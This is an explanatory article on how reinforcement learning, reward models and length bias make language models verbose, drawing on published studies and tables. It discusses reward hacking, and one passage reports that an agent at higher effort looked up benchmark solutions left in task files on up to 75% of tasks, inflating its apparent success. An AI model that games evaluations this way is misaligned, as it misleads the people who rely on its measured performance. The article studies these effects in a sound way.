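# Why Reinforcement Learning Makes Language Models Verbose, and How Rewards and Training Data Can Correct It

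## How does reward change what a language model writes?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is then updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, apply it late in training, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. It has made models much better at following instructions and solving problems in mathematics and programming, but it also tends to make them verbose. Verbosity means length that adds nothing to correctness or usefulness, so a two-paragraph reply to a yes-or-no question can be more verbose than a ten-page proof of a hard theorem.

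The designer of a language model wants correct, useful answers without needless length. Nobody can compute that goal directly, so training uses a substitute score, called the proxy reward. The finished model also depends on the formula that converts scores into updates and on the training problems. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the reward, formula and problems together favour, whether or not the designer intended it.

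### Responses, reasoning and answers

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software draws one of them. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. A model treated as a probability distribution over responses is usually called a policy. A response ends when the policy draws a special end marker or reaches the developer's length limit. An update that makes the end marker slightly less likely at many positions will therefore lengthen responses.

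*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of what a language model writes before reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had learned only to continue text, was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Developers first correct this by training the model to imitate example replies. They then use reinforcement learning to fit its style to what people prefer and to raise its success on tasks with checkable results.

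Many current models write a response in two parts. They first work through the problem in the reasoning, or chain of thought, which products often hide from the user, and then write the answer that the user reads. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that such models had become a standard part of new releases by July 2026. Either part can be verbose. A padded answer wastes the reader's time, while padded reasoning wastes computing power and makes the user wait. A reward may score one part and ignore the other.

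### One training step

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition math problem. The policy writes several responses, which differ because it samples each token at random. Each response gets a score. The training algorithm subtracts the expected score for that prompt to get the advantage, which is positive for a response that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse. The update then changes $\theta$ to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

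The Chinese company DeepSeek published its settings for one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions and 16 sampled responses to each, for a total of 512 responses. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens after that.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the expected score from the group itself. If the $G$ responses to one prompt have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

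$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Take a group of four, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation:

| Response | Length in tokens | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
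|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | yes | 1 | +1 | more likely |
| B | 4,000 | yes | 1 | +1 | more likely |
| C | 400 | no | 0 | −1 | less likely |
| D | 4,000 | no | 0 | −1 | less likely |

(The round numbers depend on dividing by $G$ inside the standard deviation, the convention in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025). Dividing by $G-1$ gives advantages of about ±0.87.)

These advantages don't depend on length. Response B used ten times as many tokens as A to reach the same result, and both received the same advantage. Basic GRPO also assigns a response's advantage to every token in it, so if B contains one decisive step and thirty needless re-checks, the update reinforces the re-checks along with the step. Over many groups, this effect should cancel out if re-checking is unrelated to success, but if the two are even slightly positively correlated, the model learns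 to re-check more.

The size of a response's advantage depends on how the rest of its group did. When one response in sixteen is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, and the fifteen wrong ones get about −0.26 each. When all sixteen are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the policy already produces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a model that never samples a correct response to a problem gets no reward signal from it. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among responses a model could already write. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority voting over many samples,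 but did not change the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct. This result comes from one small model on two sets of mathematics problems, and it may not hold for longer training runs. Shifting probability can still improve accuracy a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also proves that GRPO with a correctness reward raises a model's probability of success above its starting level.

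### Where the score comes from

For most requests, no program can tell whether an answer is good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles these by learning a score from people's choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the method that later work followed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example replies and ranked the model's outputs from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and its prediction served as the reward. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among the faults that remained.

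When a program can check the result, developers can do without the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. In mathematics the function compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness was hard to determine.

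Raschka explains that the reward in this scheme depends only on the final answer and the format, not on the content of the reasoning. The update still changes the reasoning, because it applies the response's advantage to the reasoning tokens too. It therefore reinforces or discourages long reasoning based on the answer and format of the response.

Developers often use both kinds of reward to train one model. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used reward models for general requests but only rules for mathematics, code and logic, because it had found that learned reward models could be exploited in large training runs. The reward model for helpfulness judged only the final summary, not the reasoning. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses, chosen so that the preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset, to keep the reward model from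 simply learning to favor long text. DeepSeek also limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

### The KL penalty

Most versions of this training include a term that keeps the policy near a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

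where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses drawn from the policy, $R(x,y)$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference policy considered unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of doing so.

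The best possible policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, so each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) uses this result to reason about what RLVR ought to do. With $\beta = 0.5$, a correct response with reward 1 gains a factor of about 7.4 over a wrong one with reward 0. Two correct responses gain the same factor, so if response A was three times as likely as response B before training, it should still be three times as likely afterwards, however much longer B is. In theory, then, rewarding correctness should not shift probability from short correct responses to long ones, although the average length can still change if correct responses tend to be longer than wrong ones.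 However, the same paper cites repeated observations that models write less varied responses after RLVR, so in real training probability does move between responses of equal reward.

Whether to keep the penalty depends largely on the reward. A reward model is reliable only for text like the text it was trained on, so Liu and colleagues argue that RLHF needs the penalty to keep the policy from drifting to text where the scores mean little. A program that checks a final answer doesn't have this limitation, and they drop the penalty, as does *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026). Other recent work keeps it. DeepSeek lowered the coefficient $\beta$ from 0.04 for DeepSeekMath to 0.001 for R1-Zero, and during the R1-Zero run it replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. If the reference policy writes short responses, the penalty discourages a shift to long ones. This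 restraint mostly disappears when $\beta$ is zero or close to it, or when the reference is updated along with the policy.

### The full objective, and how PPO differs

With these pieces in place, the objective that GRPO maximises, in the form that *DeepSeekMath* gives, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right], \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

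The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts and over groups of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to each prompt, $S_i$ is what response $i$ contributes, $A_i$ is the advantage from the formula above, and $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty, which the algorithm estimates token by token. The ratio

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

compares the probability of token $t$ in response $i$ under the policy being updated with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that wrote the responses. Raising $w_{i,t}$ when $A_i$ is positive, and lowering it when $A_i$ is negative, increases the objective. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number the developer chooses, and together with the minimum it removes any gain from pushing a token's probability further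 than that in one round.

The factor $1/|y_i|$, called length normalisation, divides a response's contribution by its number of tokens. Some versions of GRPO omit it. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, uses one ratio for the whole response and does not divide by the number of tokens.

GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, and keeps its clipping. PPO gets its expected score from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. DeepSeek considers this prediction especially hard for long reasoning, since a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. PPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it in the objective. DeepSeek notes that subtracting the penalty at each token may implicitly penalize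 length and keep responses from growing, because the penalties add up. In DeepSeek's comparison on one set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

### Four ways in for a hidden incentive

A hidden incentive is a pressure on the model's behaviour that the designer did not intend. In the training loop just described, it can come from the score, what the score leaves out, the weights in the objective, or the choice of problems. Each of these can make the model's output longer.

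Reward hacking means raising a proxy reward in a way that lowers achievement of the true goal, and it usually happens when the proxy scores the wrong thing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward model compresses many human standards into one number, which preserves easily learned surface features, such as an authoritative tone, tidy formatting or length, better than subtler qualities. If the people ranking answers chose the longer one more often than its quality justified, the reward model learns to give points for length, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

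A reward can also be accurate but omit something that matters. The checker in the four-response example graded every response correctly, yet it gave 400 tokens and 4,000 tokens the same score. *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) observes that such a reward doesn't penalize extra tokens. Any habit that accompanies correct answers can therefore become more common, whatever its length.

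Even with a flawless reward, the objective may give some responses more weight than others. Length normalisation penalises each token of the 4,000-token wrong response a tenth as much as each token of the 400-token wrong response. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. A designer who inspected only the reward would miss both effects.

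The choice of training problems can also affect response length. Groups in which every response is correct have no effect on the policy, so developers commonly remove easy problems to save computing time. Bounhar and colleagues argue that this leaves mainly problems that need long reasoning, and that a model rewarded on those also writes at length on problems that need only a few lines.

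## When is a longer response a better one?

The designer's goal of correct and useful answers without needless length is still too vague to judge a response by. Here, an answer is precise if it is correct, gives readers what they need to understand and use it, and would be worse if any part were cut. A one-word answer can fail this test. If two medicines are safe together only at low doses, "yes" is not enough for a patient who asks whether they are safe together. An answer also fails if it is so dense that the reader has to reconstruct missing steps.

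Reasoning usually has no reader, so what counts is its effect on the answer. Write $a(L)$ for a model's accuracy on a problem when it reasons for $L$ tokens. A further $\Delta$ tokens of reasoning are needless if

$$a(L+\Delta) - a(L) \le 0$$

By this definition, a re-check that catches a mistake once in fifty attempts is not verbose. It may still not be worth doing, because the extra accuracy may not justify the extra tokens. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

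### What length costs and what it buys

Long responses use more computing power, and providers bill for reasoning tokens as well as for the answer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured this cost on eight recent models that let users choose the effort level. They looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting, so extra effort could not turn a failure into a success. On one set of software-engineering tasks, the average cost for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

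A long answer also takes longer to read, and it can make readers more confident in it than its accuracy justifies. This overconfidence is easy to miss because readers who trust a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

A longer response can be better because an answer may need explanation, evidence or warnings to be of any use. Writing out its reasoning also lets a model build on intermediate results, which can help it solve more problems. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests models on abstract puzzles, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37.6% of the full tasks with reasoning and 21.8% without it.

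### Wrong responses are usually longer

If longer reasoning helped in general, one might expect correct responses to be the longer ones. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. They averaged the lengths of correct and wrong responses from four models, two trained to reason at length and two not. These are their figures, in tokens, for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and for the harder AIME 2024:

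| Model | MATH500, correct | MATH500, wrong | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (reasoning) | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

Wrong responses were also longer for all four models on a third benchmark, of science and engineering questions, though only slightly for Phi-4 (406 tokens against 383). Fatemi and colleagues conclude that brevity and accuracy are correlated, contrary to the widespread belief that high accuracy requires very long reasoning.

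However, these averages mix different problems, and models tend to write longer responses and make more errors on hard ones. Suppose a model tries an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each. It always uses 1,000 tokens on the easy one and gets it right 90 times, and it always uses 10,000 tokens on the hard one and gets it right 10 times. Length is unrelated to success on either problem, yet the correct responses average 1,900 tokens, because most of them come from the easy problem, and the wrong ones average 9,100. Difficulty alone can therefore produce a gap of 7,200 tokens, about the size of the gaps for the two reasoning models in the table.

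The same problem affects *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters when its answer to a medical question was wrong and 3,648 when it was right. The paper proposes using length to flag unreliable answers. That could work even if difficulty explains the whole gap, because length can predict errors without causing them. But in that case, the gap would give developers no reason to expect shorter reasoning to improve the answers.

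Token limits can also distort the relationship between length and accuracy, because a response that reaches the limit has the maximum length and is nearly always wrong, having been cut off before it gives an answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that, on six mathematics benchmarks, longer responses were still more often wrong among those that finished. The trend was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate examples.

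### Comparing responses to the same problem

Comparing many responses to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) did this with the two R1-Distill models in the table above, drawing ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and keeping only the problems that had both correct and wrong responses. On those problems, wrong responses were longer than correct ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar check on the same two models and found that correct responses were shorter on most questions.

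Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, tested larger models, up to 670 billion parameters. They drew 20 responses to each question, discarded those that never finished reasoning, and compared the accuracy of the shortest, a random one and the longest. Averaged over three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, the results in percent were:

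| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (670B) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The longest responses did badly everywhere. The shortest response's advantage over a random one was much smaller for three of the four models, and it disappeared for the 670B model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

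Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 reasoning traces per question from ten models, on 300 mathematics questions and the GPQA Diamond set. They subtracted the average length for each question from the length of each trace, did the same with correctness, and correlated the differences. For most models, shorter traces were more accurate. The link was clearest on hard mathematics questions and mixed on easy ones, where some models occasionally did better with longer traces.

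Correct responses are not always shorter than wrong ones. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that they tend to be shorter in reasoning models, but found no stable link between length and correctness in most models without reasoning training. Hassid and colleagues found that correct responses were about as long as wrong ones, or slightly longer, on the third of GPQA Diamond questions that were hardest for each model. Very short responses can also be less accurate. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ranked ten responses to each question by length and computed the accuracy at each rank. For one reasoning model, the second-shortest response was most accurate on the MATH benchmark and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For another, the shortest was most accurate on MATH. Both models had only 1.5 billion parameters,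 and a cap of about 8,000 tokens may have lowered the accuracy of their longest responses.

None of these comparisons proves that length causes errors, because a model that has taken a wrong turn may write more as it keeps searching. To test for causation, Feng and colleagues took wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1, cut each one off after an abandoned attempt, and let the model continue eight times from that point, with the attempt either kept or deleted. The model reached the right answer in 20.9% of continuations when they kept the first abandoned attempt and in 29.4% when they deleted it. For the last abandoned attempt, the figures were 9.7% and 23.8%. Failed attempts therefore do harm if they stay in the text, even after the model has abandoned them. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning which makes progress does any harm.

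Hassid and colleagues also had QwQ-32B write ten responses to each of 1,000 questions, then trained versions of another 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest, the longest or a random response to each question. The model trained on the shortest responses averaged 57.9% on the three competitions, compared with 56.3% for the random set and 56.0% for the longest. It also used 5.8% fewer reasoning tokens than the model trained on the random set. The differences in accuracy are small for a test of 90 problems, but there is no sign that training on shorter responses reduced accuracy.

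### What happens when the budget changes

A developer can also control the length directly and measure the accuracy. One method, budget forcing, adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to finish early and cuts the reasoning off when the token budget runs out. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) applied it to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 60 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 46.5% with 4,000, 53.8% with 8,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

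The study is better evidence that gains diminish than that they reverse at a particular length. The early gains are large and shrink steadily, but the decline at the end is much less certain because 0.9 points is about half a problem on a test of 60. The paper's figures also conflict. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, it reports that 61 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which would mean a net loss of 18 correct answers. Yet the reported accuracy rose by 1.1 points over the same range.

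*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a much larger reversal. After an initial rise, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as forced continuation increased the average reasoning length from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. But forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped is unusual, and the result may be weak evidence about models that reason for that long without being forced.

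The effort settings in current products are a fairer test, because developers train the models to use them. Raschka notes that each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6 has about five or six such settings. Raising the setting often helps a great deal. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 180 spatial tasks for AI agents, and its success rate rose from 35.0% at low effort to 50.6% at maximum, while output grew from 73,200 to 249,900 tokens per task. Each percentage point gained took about 6,400 extra tokens between low and medium effort, and about 17,200 between high and maximum.

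*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) compared 11 models at several settings on 820 problems. The whole leaderboard spans about three units on its ability scale. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 units between low and high effort, as much as the gap between two quite different leading models. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 units from its last increase in effort, well within the margin of error. Extra thinking helped most on problems that call for reasoning and least on those that depend on knowledge or retrieval.

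Thinking longer also helps little with simple perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, plausibly because writing more text does not help the model see the picture better.

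Gains also shrink when a model already scores near the top. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right meaning of a word in context. With more effort, the weak GPT-5 Nano improved from 77.0% to 84.3%, while GPT-5.5 went from 95.0% to 95.6% and Grok 4.3 slipped from 93.1% to 92.9%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored half a point lower on a programming benchmark at extra-high effort than at medium, although it gained 2.3 points on AIME 2025. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance, but they suggest that the last increase in effort often brings no measurable gain.

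Length is an even poorer guide to performance when comparing different models. On a test of scientific judgment, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed one of its two highest settings to match the default performance of OpenAI's Astra. At those settings, Opus wrote a median of 47,000 to 76,000 tokens per episode, compared with 3,300 for Astra. Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while Qwen3.8 scored poorly despite reasoning at length.

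A model can also fail problems at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated the comparison four times on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. This is therefore weak evidence that extra effort harms performance, but a user who runs a task only once can't be sure that extra effort will help.

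Higher effort changes what a model does as well as how long it works. Sun and colleagues found that agents at high effort checked their work more, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. On one benchmark that had left the official solutions in its files, GPT-5.6-sol also looked them up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history containing the solutions and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning can therefore come from looking up the solutions.

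### Answers that people read

When a person will read an answer, accuracy is only part of the goal. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Readers also tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

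This trust is misplaced, and it makes the right length harder to learn from readers' ratings. If length itself raises confidence, some readers will rate a padded answer higher.

A longer explanation can help readers catch a model's mistakes, up to a point. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) cites an experiment by Friedman and colleagues that varied the length of a model's explanations. When the model's reasoning was wrong, readers detected the error most accurately with explanations of medium length, probably because a very short explanation leaves little to check and a very long one makes the mistake harder to find.

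Wang, Bilal and Zaman studied more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health. They treated repeated prompts and requests for clarification as signs that a user was having difficulty. Longer answers were not consistently harder to deal with. When answers were short, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated prompts, but this advantage faded as answers grew longer. Users had less difficulty than average with simple look-ups, and more with learning, research, comparing options and personal analysis.

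We can't tell from these data when people want detail, because a user who asks again may have received too little, too much or the wrong thing. The study does suggest that designers should expect a look-up to need less explanation than a comparison of two pension plans, and it doesn't support a general rule that shorter answers are easier to use.

### The right length depends on the question

Hard problems need more reasoning, even though shorter attempts at the same problem tend to be the correct ones. Hassid and colleagues divided the competition problems into thirds by how often each model solved them. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest. On the easiest third, its correct responses averaged 4,900 tokens and its wrong ones 13,700, but on the hardest third even the correct ones averaged 14,400. A limit of 5,000 tokens would be enough for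 most of the easy problems but would cut off most of the correct responses to the hard ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning on logic puzzles made several models more accurate on the largest grids and less accurate on smaller ones.

Models adjust the length of their responses to a question's difficulty by themselves, but imperfectly. Su and colleagues found that their two small models reasoned at greater length as easy questions became slightly harder, but sometimes stopped too early on questions beyond their ability. On more than 60% of questions, the shortest of ten responses was correct, so the extra length of the others was often unnecessary.

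Sun and colleagues tested whether newer models could choose their own effort setting from a description of the task, and found that they could not do so reliably. Starting every task at the lowest setting and raising the effort only after a check showed that the attempt had failed was simpler and worked better. This policy matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting on every model and benchmark they tried, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. It requires a way to check the result, such as a programmer's test suite, so it would not work for a patient who asks about two medicines and has no way to check the answer.

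## Why do models trained on human preferences give long answers, and can the reward model be corrected?

People who compare two answers choose the longer one slightly more often. A reward model trained on their choices gives longer answers higher scores, often far more consistently than the people did. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well, so a mild preference in the data can double the length of its answers.

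### How a mild preference grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer of two answers was preferred in three datasets. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes decided which answer was better. It won 63.1% of the time in RLCD, where a language model wrote a deliberately helpful and a deliberately unhelpful reply to each conversation. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a figure of 66% in part of OpenAssistant, whose conversations people wrote and ranked themselves.

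This preference is partly reasonable, since a fuller answer often contains more of what the reader asked for. It may also come partly from the unearned confidence that Steyvers and colleagues found in readers of longer explanations. A ranking records only which answer was preferred, so it can't be used to distinguish between these reasons.

Reward models usually learn from rankings through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

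$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the scores $r$ to make people's choices as probable as possible. If length were the only clue available and the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons, the best fit would score the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.23$. This difference is small, but it always favors the longer answer, whereas the signs of a good answer vary from question to question and are harder to learn.

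The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained relied on length much more than the rankings justified. The table shows this effect at each stage, from the data to the final policies, which they trained from 7-billion-parameter models with PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
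| Average answer before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT data had the weakest preference for length, but the reward model trained on it had the strongest. That model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little besides a preference for length. To see why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. Where it was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even in pairs the model ranked incorrectly. The reward models may therefore have learned mainly from a small number of easy pairs in which length predicted the preferred answer.

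For the last row of the table, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from answers moving to longer bins. The exact figure is uncertain because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain that occurred within bins rose to 15%. The share may be higher on Stack Exchange because answers there were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

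A policy can also write answers much longer than those in its training data. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The preferred answers were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in a set of dialogues, and 8% longer in a set of summaries. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected ones, though a 5% gap gives little reason to think that doubling an answer will improve it.

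### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything about an answer except its length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens and falls steadily on either side. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD, each above the average length before training, and kept the KL penalty. Language models imitating human raters then compared the new answers with those from the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons the new answers won, with their average length in tokens in brackets. 50% would be a tie.

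| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without the KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward with no information about content reproduced nearly all of the improvement. A preference for long answers among the simulated raters can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight ordinary answers was even longer than the answers trained with this reward, yet did no better than roughly a tie. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler would have been unlikely under the original model and therefore heavily penalized, so the policy had to reach the target length with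 more descriptive text. They did not test this directly.

The experiment undermines a common argument for RLHF, that a higher win rate shows the model has learned what people value. But it used small models with weak reward models, and no human judged the outputs, so it does not show that current reward models capture equally little of what people value.

During PPO, a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty and a rule that dropped long answers made most outputs shorter than ordinary PPO did. But the outputs were always longer than before training, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. With the length penalty, the reward did not rise at all in two of the three settings.

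Changing the comparisons worked much better on Stack Exchange. The team discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat the ordinary PPO policy's in 57% of comparisons. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, at 52.6% accuracy, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

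Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, left the data unchanged and tried to capture the length bias in a second network. During reward-model training, they combined the scores of a main network and a much smaller one. They gave the small network a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input, so that it could learn crude features such as length but not easily learn meaning. Because the small network already accounted for length, training put less pressure on the main network to learn it. They then used only the main network in PPO.

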